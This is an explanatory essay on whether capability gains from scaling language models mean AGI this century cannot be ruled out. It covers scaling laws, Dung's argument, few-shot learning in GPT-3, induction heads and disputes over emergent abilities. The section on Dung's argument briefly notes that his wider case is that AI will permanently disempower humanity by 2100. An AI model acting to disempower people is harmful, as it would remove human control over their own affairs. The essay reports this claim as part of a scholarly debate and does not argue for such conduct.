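# Do capability jumps from scaling mean that AGI this century cannot be ruled out?

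## What is the argument from scaling to AGI this century?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would surpass humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities. Whether anyone will be able to build it this century is an open question. One prominent argument starts from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means training models with more parameters on more data with more computation. Larger models do better at nearly everything, and some do things that smaller models of the same design seemed unable to do at all. Some philosophers and AI researchers infer that further scaling may lead to AGI, or even that it probably will. The philosopher Leonard Dung set out a careful version of this argument in 2024.

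### Language models and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function, that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The numbers in the function that training adjusts are called parameters, and they start out random. The model predicts the next token in a passage, the prediction is compared with the actual next token, and a learning algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) explain in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, no human has to label the data, because the right answer is whichever word comes next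 in the text, such as the word after "the cat jumped on the".

The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. It is the average of −ln *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. At one in five, the loss would be about 1.6. Researchers measure the loss on text kept out of the training set so that memorising passages doesn't improve the score.

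Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it with a simple count. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, total compute is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND$$

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to parameters, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss fell along a power law in each quantity so long as the others did not hold it back. For compute, spent in the best proportions, the law is

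$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where *C*<sub>c</sub> is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and so has no deep meaning. The exponent is what matters, and it is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, which is the drop of about 11 per cent that Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* reports. Halving the loss would take 2<sup>20</sup> times the compute, roughly a million.

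Kaplan and colleagues noted that such a curve has to flatten before it reaches zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the flattening into the formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since no one can fully predict what people will write next. The second term is the penalty for having finitely many parameters, and the third is the penalty for finite training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives *A* ≈ 406.4, *B* ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Its two penalties are 0.052 and 0.251, so its predicted loss is about 0.30 above *E*. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has a quarter as many parameters (70 billion),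 on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.084 and 0.163, about 0.25 in total, and it did beat Gopher on a large range of tests. Increasing both Chinchilla's size and its training data tenfold, which takes a hundred times the compute, would reduce the predicted excess over *E* to about 0.12.

These formulas are fitted to experiments, and the fits have changed. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and that most large models of the day had been trained on too little text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula, fitted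 to smaller training runs, became less accurate at forecasting the loss of runs that used more compute as the gap in compute widened. More compute has still gone with lower loss, but an extrapolation across many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) relies on the curve's general direction, and its exact numbers deserve little trust.

A larger gap lies between loss and ability. A law about average error in predicting tokens does not cover proving theorems or running a company. To mark this gap, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin split the scaling hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that loss falls with compute as a power law, which they consider testable but uninteresting by itself. People care about the strong version, that new cognitive abilities appear as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think nobody can falsify this version as it stands, because its proponents do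 not specify which abilities will appear or when.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Some people expect better prediction of text to turn into intelligence. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin trace the general form of this expectation to what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson in 2019. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods given more compute eventually beat programs into which experts had built their own knowledge. For language models, the best-known early statement of the expectation is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Gwern had expected the returns on size to be tailing off by then, but they were not. GPT-3 could also pick up new tasks from a few examples.

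Gwern's explanation traces what a model learns as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers the loss from 8 bits to about 5. Learning spelling and vocabulary lowers it to 3 or 4, and by around 2 the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, each gain is tiny. Always choosing the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle, rather than guessing "he" or "she" at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits. Gwern puts human performance on the same task at about 0.7 bits. To close the remaining gap, a model must learn whatever else prediction requires, such as that ice cream freezes in a freezer and that a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead. If that is right, the last small reductions in loss require the most understanding. This would also explain how a curve as flat as Kaplan's could accompany large changes in what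 models can do.

Gwern was candid about the weakness of this reasoning, which struck him as too much like a magic trick. Perhaps a low enough loss would require intelligence. It does not follow that any feasible amount of training gets there. The necessary text might not exist, or a model might go on absorbing surface facts and never arrive at anything more abstract. What moved Gwern was the result with GPT-3, more than the theory, and he knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers where its new abilities would appear. (Gwern also speaks of strong and weak scaling hypotheses, but divides them differently: on his strong version simple networks need only grow, while on his weak version, which he ascribes to DeepMind, researchers must first find the right algorithms piece by piece.)

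### Dung's argument

Dung argues from five premises that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He uses scaling only to defend the first, that humanity is capable of building AI with the power to do this. The scaling argument does not depend on the other four, which concern whether someone will build such AI, what goals it will have, whether it will act on them and whether it will succeed.

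He distinguishes three grades of AI by their cognitive capacities, meaning mental competences that contribute to achieving goals, such as memory, planning and social cognition:

- Powerful AI is superior to humans in some domains that confer significant power in today's world, for instance scientific research, military strategy or hacking.
- AGI is superior to humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities.
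- Superintelligence is vastly superior to humans in all or virtually all of them, by a margin like that between humans and dogs.

Anything that meets a later definition on this list also meets the earlier ones. Dung's definition of AGI is demanding, since a system that did every kind of mental work exactly as well as a competent person would not meet it. He thinks many kinds of powerful AI would be enough for disempowerment, so his larger argument could hold even if AGI is not reached. His first premise is about feasibility. In his sense, humanity is capable of building a system by 2100 if the system will exist by then, given enough effort from states, companies and others to build it and little enough effort to stop it.

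The argument that scaling makes AGI feasible then runs as follows.

1. In the years before Dung wrote, increases in scale brought massive improvement on virtually all interesting benchmark tasks.
2. Scale also brought qualitatively new abilities. His example is few-shot learning, in which a trained model performs a new kind of task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters.
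3. Nobody has identified an important capacity that does not improve with scale.
4. So the best supported hypothesis at present is that further scaling, perhaps with moderate adjustments to current methods, will bring about AGI.
5. The compute available for the largest training runs will keep growing, by roughly ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100 on a projection that Dung takes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.
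6. So if scaling suffices for AGI, AGI should be feasible by 2100.

The first step is a claim about benchmarks, which Dung is careful not to derive from the scaling laws. He says those laws cover only next-token prediction and nobody can use them to predict how other capacities will improve, so the claim has to rest on the benchmark record alone. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, makes this step more quickly. It cites scaling laws together with the appearance of new capabilities, and suggests that massive increases in compute could yield models of near-perfect accuracy. That cannot be right about predicting text, because *E* stays the same however much compute one adds. It may be true of tasks that matter to people, but the scaling law does not support that claim.

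Most of the difficulty lies in the move to step 4. Even if every important capacity improves with scale, some may not improve enough for AGI. In the Chinchilla formula, for example, the loss falls with every increase in parameters and data but never gets below *E*. A capacity such as long-range planning might likewise keep improving towards a ceiling below the human level, and the evidence in steps 1 to 3 would be the same.

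Dung accepts that progress might stop short of human-level reasoning, but argues that this would be an odd coincidence. He estimates that the gap in usefulness and benchmark performance between GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of the series in 2018, and GPT-4, among the most powerful when he wrote, was much larger than the gap between GPT-4 and human-level reasoning. It would be odd if gains that had come so far stopped just before the end. Such a stop might not be a coincidence, however, because the models train on text that humans wrote. Dung replies that language models process faster and have larger working memories than people, so they might reason better than the people who produced their data, and that the data increasingly include more than text. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that human data must impose a human ceiling, but it leaves open whether some other ceiling exists. The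 coincidence argument also measures progress by the distance covered. On a power law, each further cut in loss of a given size requires a larger multiple of compute than the one before, so the shorter stretch that remains could require more compute.

Step 3 is a different kind of claim, namely that something has not been found. Its strength depends on how hard people have looked and what they would count as finding it. Critics have proposed several ingredients that language models might lack, including causal models of the world and the ability to learn from little data. Dung replies that existing models typically have some version of each, and he puts the burden of proof on the critics to specify what is missing and why scale would not supply it.

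### Two conclusions

Before arguing for scaling, Dung concedes that predicting technology is very hard and often impossible. He says this difficulty should discourage anyone from being certain that AGI will arrive in a particular period, and should equally prevent anyone from being extremely confident that it will not arrive by 2100. The second point is the paper's modest conclusion. Its ambitious conclusion is that scaling will probably be enough to produce AGI. The two appear a few paragraphs apart, and it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing.

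The conclusions need very different support. The ambitious one requires every step to hold, including the doubtful inference from "improves" to "improves enough". It also needs a premise that is not on the list, that scaling will probably be sufficient. Step 4 is only that this is the *best supported* hypothesis, and a hypothesis can be better supported than each of its rivals while being less likely than all of them together. If scaling alone has a 35 per cent chance of being sufficient, and four other accounts of how AI will develop share the rest about equally, then scaling is about twice as likely as any one of the others but will probably not suffice.

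The modest conclusion, that we should not be extremely confident there will be no AGI by 2100, needs much less support. It rests mainly on the unreliability of technological forecasts, which is not among the six steps. The first two steps help by showing that AGI is more than an idle possibility, since current methods have made some progress towards it and have produced surprising results. Step 3 is unnecessary. Even if a critic found a capacity that scaling does not improve, being extremely confident that there will be no AGI by 2100 would also require believing that nobody will find another way to supply that capacity in about three quarters of a century. If the strong scaling hypothesis makes no exact predictions, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin charge, then its past successes are weaker evidence than they seem. That undermines the claim that scaling will probably suffice, but it does much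 less harm to the modest conclusion.

Dung argues that even if scaling fails, other breakthroughs could make AGI possible, and that there is a lot of time for them. When he wrote, more years remained until 2100 than had passed since 1956, when AI research is often said to have begun. He infers that it is wise to give AGI by 2100 a significant probability, which is a stronger claim than the modest conclusion but weaker than the ambitious one. This argument does not support the thesis that scaling suffices, since it starts from the assumption that the thesis is false.

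Not everyone who reasons conditionally about scaling is so hopeful about the other branch. *Will scaling work*, an essay in the form of a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, has a similar structure. *Will scaling work* allows for powerful AI by 2040 or much sooner if scaling continues to deliver, but describes the path to AGI as much longer and more intractable if it does not. The disagreement with Dung is about how likely AGI remains once scaling has failed, and a little arithmetic shows for whom it matters. Write *s* for the probability that scaling leads to AGI by 2100, and *b* for the probability that something else does, given that scaling does not. The total is

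$$s + (1 - s)\,b$$

Someone who sets *s* at 0.3 gets a probability of AGI this century of 0.44 if *b* is 0.2 and about 0.31 if *b* is 0.01. That person rejects the ambitious conclusion but is far from ruling AGI out in either case. If someone is nearly sure that scaling won't lead to AGI and sets *s* at 0.01, the same two values of *b* give 0.21 and 0.02, so the result depends almost entirely on *b*.

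## Did few-shot learning appear because of scale?

Few-shot learning is Dung's example of an ability produced by scale. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives the usual account that the increase in scale from GPT-2 to GPT-3 led to surprising behaviour that was "mostly absent" in the smaller model. If that is right, enlarging a model can give it a new way of learning, and enlarging it again may bring further surprises. But comparing two models can't show whether the smaller one lacked the ability or had it too weakly for anyone to notice. OpenAI also trained a series of models of sizes in between, and their scores are a better test.

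### The GPT-3 experiments

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of similar design, ranging from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3. They tested each model with an instruction and no examples (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as fit in the model's 2,048-token limit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The the models' parameters stayed fixed during testing, so any improvement from the examples came from processing them in the prompt.

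Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size and few-shot scores rose faster. Results varied considerably between tasks, as three examples show. The first task is adding two numbers below 100, where only the exact answer counts. The second, TriviaQA, consists of general-knowledge questions, such as who painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*. In the third, cycled letters, the model has to restore a word whose letters have been rotated, such as turning "lyinevitab" into "inevitably". The table gives the percentage of correct answers without examples and with them (50 examples for addition, 64 for TriviaQA and 100 for cycled letters). Each model in the table is ten to thirteen times larger than the one above it.

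| Parameters | Two-digit addition | TriviaQA | Cycled letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.7 → 2.0 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 0.6 → 4.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.9 → 4.5 | 19.7 → 32.1 | 0.0 → 14.5 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 → 55.5 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 2.6 → 27.7 |
| 175 billion | 76.9 → 100 | 64.3 → 71.2 | 3.7 → 37.9 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA and cycled letters rises gradually with model size, while accuracy on addition barely changes at first and then rises sharply. Given examples, the model with 6.7 billion parameters got 11.9 per cent of two-digit sums right, and the next model, twice as large, got 55.5 per cent. Three-digit addition improved later, from under 10 per cent at 13 billion parameters to 80.2 per cent at 175 billion. Some of that second jump may come from the spacing of the models. The largest model is 13 times the size of the one before it, compared with 1.7 to 2.8 times elsewhere in the series,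 and no model in between was tested.

Memorisation doesn't explain GPT-3's arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems in their test and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers also looked like mistakes in calculation, such as not carrying a one.

However, the jump was mainly in the ability to add. GPT-3 with no examples (76.9 per cent) did better than the 13-billion-parameter model with fifty (55.5 per cent). The smaller model also did better with one example (73 per cent) than with fifty. If it had been learning addition from the examples, it should have done better with fifty. So the steepest curve in the paper is poor evidence that learning from examples appeared suddenly.

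The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores is better evidence. Brown and colleagues observe that it often grows with model size, and suggest that larger models may be better at learning from context. On cycled letters, the gap grows from 4 points to 34. On TriviaQA, it grows from 3 points to 12 to 16, then shrinks to 7 because GPT-3 could answer many more questions without examples. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, it grows unevenly from 9.6 points for the smallest model to 15 for the largest.

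Part of the SuperGLUE gap has little to do with learning. One of the eight tasks is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Without examples, the seven smaller models all scored zero. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so they presumably weren't answering in the required form. With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent, no better than guessing. The examples seem to have helped only with the form of the answer, yet going from 0 to 50 on one task in eight adds about six points to the average.

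Cycled letters is a clearer case. No model could do it from the instruction alone, and such an artificial puzzle is unlikely to be common in the training data, though Brown and colleagues could not rule this out. They conclude that the model does appear to learn the task at test time. The smallest model also appears to learn it a little. A hundred examples multiplied its score by about seven and GPT-3's by about ten, so the ratios are not very different, although GPT-3 gained far more points. The choice of metric causes trouble for many supposed jumps. The ability does not appear suddenly at any model size in the series. In a companion puzzle, spelling a reversed word forwards, even GPT-3 scored only 0.44 per cent with a hundred examples.

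GPT-2 had shown traces of the ability too. With tasks specified through the prompt, it answered 4 per cent of questions correctly on the Natural Questions benchmark and scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, which tests answering questions in conversation. GPT-3's few-shot scores on the same benchmarks were about 30 per cent and 85. It is fair to call the ability "mostly absent" in GPT-2 based on Natural Questions, but not based on CoQA.

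### Inside the models

The scores measure how much models gain from examples, but not how they do it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for the mechanism in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The GPT models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson and colleagues found that two heads in different layers can work together to continue a pattern. For example, if a story has already mentioned the Dursleys, which the model splits into the tokens "Durs" and "leys", the heads can help it predict "leys" when "Durs" comes up again.

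1. When the model first processed "leys", a head in an earlier layer copied a record of the preceding token, "Durs", to that position.
2. At the second "Durs", a head in a later layer compares the current token with the records stored at earlier positions. It finds a match at "leys".
3. That head then copies "leys" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The later of the two is called an induction head. Its rule is that if B followed A before, B will probably follow A again. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training, and Olsson and colleagues use repeated random sequences to identify induction heads. The rule can also lead to wrong predictions. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", an induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction after the next "Mrs", even if the text introduces "Mrs Potter" there. The models became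 worse at predicting "Potter" at that first mention once their induction heads had formed.

Unscrambling words takes much more than copying a surname, but a looser version of the same rule could do more than copy. If a head matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, it can relate a new question to earlier questions in the prompt and use the answers that followed them. Olsson and colleagues report that the heads they identified by literal copying also seem to take part in more abstract pattern completion.

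"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training to find out when induction heads form. It measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. This difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose abruptly to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. Since loss is −ln *p*, a difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gave the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models was perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training.

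Small models went through the same change, except those with a single layer, in which the two-step mechanism is impossible because the second head needs the output of the first. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that each head could mix information about a token with information about the one before it, which makes the first step unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared.

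The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did no such removals on their full-scale models, and for some they had only about fifteen snapshots of training, which makes the coincidence in timing weaker evidence. The models may have learned at that point to combine layers in general, with induction heads as one result among several. Olsson and colleagues say they have only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

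Other experiments show that a simple form of few-shot learning can appear without a large model. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a transformer trained to label an item by using labelled examples in its context. For a while its accuracy was about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Then its loss fell sharply and its accuracy reached 99.99 per cent, just as induction heads formed in its second layer. It could also label items and use pairs of labels that were not in its training data, so it had not memorised the answers. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied two-layer transformers on a minimal task and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long.

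The induction rule lowers the loss only if the training text repeats itself, as stories do with names and manuals with technical terms. Without such repetition, training would not favor induction heads in a model of any size. Brown and colleagues point out that a single passage of training text sometimes contains the same small task several times. For example, a model that predicts the end of a vocabulary list from its beginning is already doing a few-shot task, although nobody set out to teach it one. Olsson and colleagues saw the same abrupt change when they trained some of their small models on a different dataset, so it was not peculiar to one collection of text.

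This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that few-shot learning needs billions of parameters. The abrupt change happens during training in both small and large models. Even the smallest of the eight GPT-3 models had twelve layers, so it probably formed induction heads too. If so, the presence of induction heads cannot by itself explain why the largest GPT-3 model succeeded where the smaller ones failed.

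By Olsson and colleagues' measure, large models gain no more from context than small ones, but Brown and colleagues, using a different measure, found that large models often benefit more from examples. A larger model already predicts the 50th token better, and improving by the same amount from a better starting point is probably harder, so larger models may use extra mechanisms that the constant difference doesn't show. Few-shot tests also require more than noticing a pattern. To continue a list of translations, for example, a model must know both languages.

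### Do the examples teach the task or identify it?

That last point suggests a more sceptical interpretation of the GPT-3 results. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) argues that a model can't learn French from a hundred pairs of French and English sentences, since nobody could learn a language from so little. On this interpretation, the model can translate only if it already learned French in training, and the examples just show that the prompt calls for a translation.

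An experiment by another blogger, janus, which nost recounts, supports this. When GPT-3 failed to translate without examples, it often produced a blank line or more French instead of a translation. When it did translate, the results seemed about as good as those it gave with examples. An average score hides this difference, because a mixture of good translations and blank lines can score the same as uniformly mediocre translations. The zeros on the word-meaning task also fit this account, and the cycled letters results partly fit it. For several of the puzzles in that group, the written instruction was only to unscramble the letters into a word, and the examples made clear which kind of scrambling to undo.

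If prompts work this way, few-shot scores depend on both whether the model can do the task and whether it can tell which task is wanted. A small model may fail only because it can't tell which task is wanted. In support, nost cites BERT-Large, a transformer about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, which did about as well after further training on each task as GPT-3 did with examples in the prompt. In nost's view, scaling mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have, making them more reliable and easier to bring out.

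The comparison with BERT shows that a small model can be trained to do these tasks, but few-shot learning means doing them without further training. BERT's retraining changed its parameters, often using more examples than GPT-3 received, so its success doesn't show that it could pick up a task from a prompt as well as GPT-3 could.

In-context learning also can't consist only of identifying a known task. The small transformer in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* correctly handled pairs of labels that were new to it, so it had to get from the context, not from memory, which label went with which item. This counts against nost's account of what the examples do, but it supports nost's larger claim because the model was tiny.

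Another reply is that working out what a prompt asks for is itself a useful ability. nost discusses an OpenAI test in which the smallest models made little sense of questions about the first and second US presidents. Somewhat larger models understood that the answer was a president but answered George Washington both times, and only the largest got both right. This can be described as better guessing of what the questioner meant, but understanding requests is a large part of understanding language, and a system that surpassed humans in virtually all cognitive capacities would have to be good at it.

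nost later retreated on some points. The original essay treats arithmetic as the one known case in which scale seemed to flip a switch. An addendum concedes that preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, included two tasks with a sudden rise at around 100 billion parameters. Another acknowledges a paper of March 2021, which nost had not read when writing the essay, on a way of tuning prompts that made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, so some of the earlier difference had come from poor prompting.

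### Created or strengthened

The evidence suggests that scale strengthened few-shot learning but did not create it. The smallest GPT-3 model improved a little with examples on an artificial puzzle, two-layer transformers can learn simple associations from context, and the scores that depend most on examples rise with model size without a sudden jump. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík reaches a related conclusion about emergent abilities, which are often defined as those present in larger models and absent from smaller ones. He objects that this definition leaves out the internal mechanisms. If people had only ever built large models, he argues, they could not have defined these abilities by comparison with small ones, but the abilities would still have arisen and had causes. He attributes them to the dynamics of learning as well as to size.

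Multi-digit arithmetic is a better candidate for an ability that scale created, though even there "created" is doubtful. The smallest model got 2 per cent of two-digit additions right, which may show a little skill or almost none, since a program that always answered 99 would get 1 per cent right.

The argument from scaling to AGI is stronger if scale did create few-shot learning, because there would then be at least one case in which enlarging a model produced a new general ability, and it would be reasonable to expect others. That expectation would still rest on very few cases, and we couldn't predict from it which abilities would come next or whether they would include the ones AGI needs. nost grants that perfect prediction of text would require a large fraction of all human abilities, and that more compute might eventually achieve it. The dispute is over whether that would take one more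 order of magnitude of compute or a hundred. Those who expect one usually point to how much cleverer GPT-3 was than GPT-2, but this reason is much weaker if GPT-3 was mainly more reliable.

If scale strengthens abilities that models already have, we should expect larger models to do reliably what current ones do occasionally. This doesn't affect Dung's claim about improving benchmark scores, but it removes his main example of a qualitatively new ability, and with it some of the support for his ambitious conclusion that scaling will probably suffice for AGI. Defending that conclusion would require finding at least weak forms of the necessary abilities in existing models, and then arguing that scaling will make them strong enough.

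This does much less to weaken the modest conclusion that AGI this century cannot be ruled out. A weak ability is easy to miss, so the apparent absence of some abilities in current models is not a good reason to be extremely confident that there will be no AGI by 2100. A researcher in 2020 who gave the 125-million-parameter model fifty worked sums as examples and found that 98% of its answers were wrong would have had little reason to expect a perfect score from a larger model of the same design.

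## How are emergent abilities measured, and do the jumps survive another metric?

As language models grow, they seem to go from failing to succeeding at dozens of tasks, including arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects these cases and defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper adds that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. The argument from scaling to AGI relies on this unpredictability, because if abilities can appear without warning, the failures of existing models are weak evidence about larger ones. But the evidence that abilities appear without warning consists of test scores, which depend on how the tester marks the answers.

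### How a task comes to count as emergent

Wei and colleagues compare models within a family, which a developer has trained in much the same way at several sizes. Their main families are OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They test each model on the same benchmark and plot its score against the compute used to train it. They then compare the scores with the level expected from guessing, which is 25 per cent on a test with four options and about zero when the model has to write out the answer. A task counts as emergent if the smaller models stay near that level and models trained with more than some amount of compute score well above it.

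One of their examples is a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models score close to zero on it below 13 billion parameters. Scores rise with the 13-billion-parameter model, which took 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train. Another example is Word in Context, the word-meaning task on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3's architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, a model of the same general kind, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a hundred times the compute at which the arithmetic scores rose.

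These thresholds mark where a score rises above chance, which can be far below mastery. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model still got more than nine in ten three-digit additions wrong. The threshold for an ability also varies between models. The LaMDA models needed about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to rise above chance on the same arithmetic benchmark. On 14 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model did not, although both had more parameters and training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

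Wei and colleagues set no numerical cut-off for "near chance". Two of them classified the curves for 210 BIG-bench tasks by judgement. They listed 25 tasks on which performance first rose with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and others on which it first rose with PaLM. On dozens more, even the largest models did no better than guessing. Wei and colleagues call tasks that models cannot yet do "prime candidates for future emergence".

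### What shapes the curve

Model sizes differ by large factors, so researchers usually plot scale on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same distance. On such an axis, a score that grows in proportion to compute looks like a jump. Suppose four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 0.09, 0.9, 9 and 90 per cent. These points lie on a straight line on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis they stay near the bottom until the last one. Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replies that GPT-3's arithmetic scores still spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters on a linear axis, and that a logarithmic axis is appropriate anyway because developers scale models up by factors.

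The threshold at which an ability appears also depends on whether scale is measured in parameters or training compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher beat chance at 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla at 70 billion. These thresholds differ by a factor of four in parameters but nearly coincide in training compute, at roughly 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

Wide gaps between model sizes can make a rise look sharper than it is, as they may have done for GPT-3's three-digit addition. The gap is wider still among the Gopher models that Wei and colleagues list, which jump from 7.1 billion parameters to 280 billion. Wei accepts that the improvement might well be smooth with enough sizes in between. He cares more that the score is flat below some size and rises above it, so that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the flat part.

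Most curves also have only one training run at each size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes experiments in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each scale on counting and addition, changing only the random seed. Near the scale where the ability appears, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The share that succeeded grew smoothly with scale. A researcher with one run per size could therefore get a sharp or smooth curve by luck. In a further experiment with language models, the two groups remained distinct under a continuous metric, so the choice of metric did not create the gap between failure and success in that case.

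BIG-bench's creators tried to put numbers on the shape of a curve. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas for their two measures. Arrange the scores from the smallest model to the largest, and let *d*<sub>i</sub> be the difference between each score and the next. Let *I* be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest came from a smaller model than the lowest did. Then

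$$\text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(d_i^2)}} \qquad\qquad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median}(d_i^2)}}$$

One large step greatly increases the mean of the squared differences but usually does not change their median, so a curve with a single jump has low linearity and high breakthroughness. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The differences are 5, 10 and 70, so breakthroughness is 85/10 = 8.5 and linearity is about 85/41 = 2.1. If the scores had climbed from 5 to 90 in three equal steps, both measures would be 3.

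Neither measure reflects how much a model has improved. On a four-option test, scores of 25.0, 25.1, 25.2, 25.1 and 27.0 per cent are all close to guessing, yet they have a breakthroughness of 20, more than twice that of the curve that reaches 90 per cent. A high value can therefore help identify tasks worth examining, but someone still has to check the scores to see whether the improvement is large.

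### The objection from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that researchers produce many of these jumps themselves by choosing a metric that distorts smooth progress. Their derivation starts from the scaling laws. If the loss per token, −ln *p*, falls smoothly as a model grows, then *p*, the probability of the right token, rises smoothly too. Now suppose that the answer is *L* tokens long and the tester uses exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

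$$P(\text{whole answer right}) \approx p^L$$

The tester could instead count the wrong tokens, of which there will on average be about

$$L(1-p)$$

This is close to token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. For a ten-token answer, the two metrics give the following results.

| Probability that each token is right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
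|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Between the first and second rows, the number of wrong tokens falls by three and exact match rises by 11 points. Between the second and third, the number falls by only one and a half, but exact match rises by 49 points. A tester who sees only exact match will think the model improved little at first and a great deal later. This simple model assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true, but its curves resemble the published ones.

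The model also limits how much the metric can explain. Exact match equals *e* raised to minus *L* times the loss per token, so going from 10 to 90 per cent requires that loss to fall to about 1/22 of its value, however many tokens the answer has. If the loss follows a power law that tends to zero, a longer answer delays the rise but does not make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. A steep rise between two models of similar size therefore means that performance on individual tokens also improved quickly.

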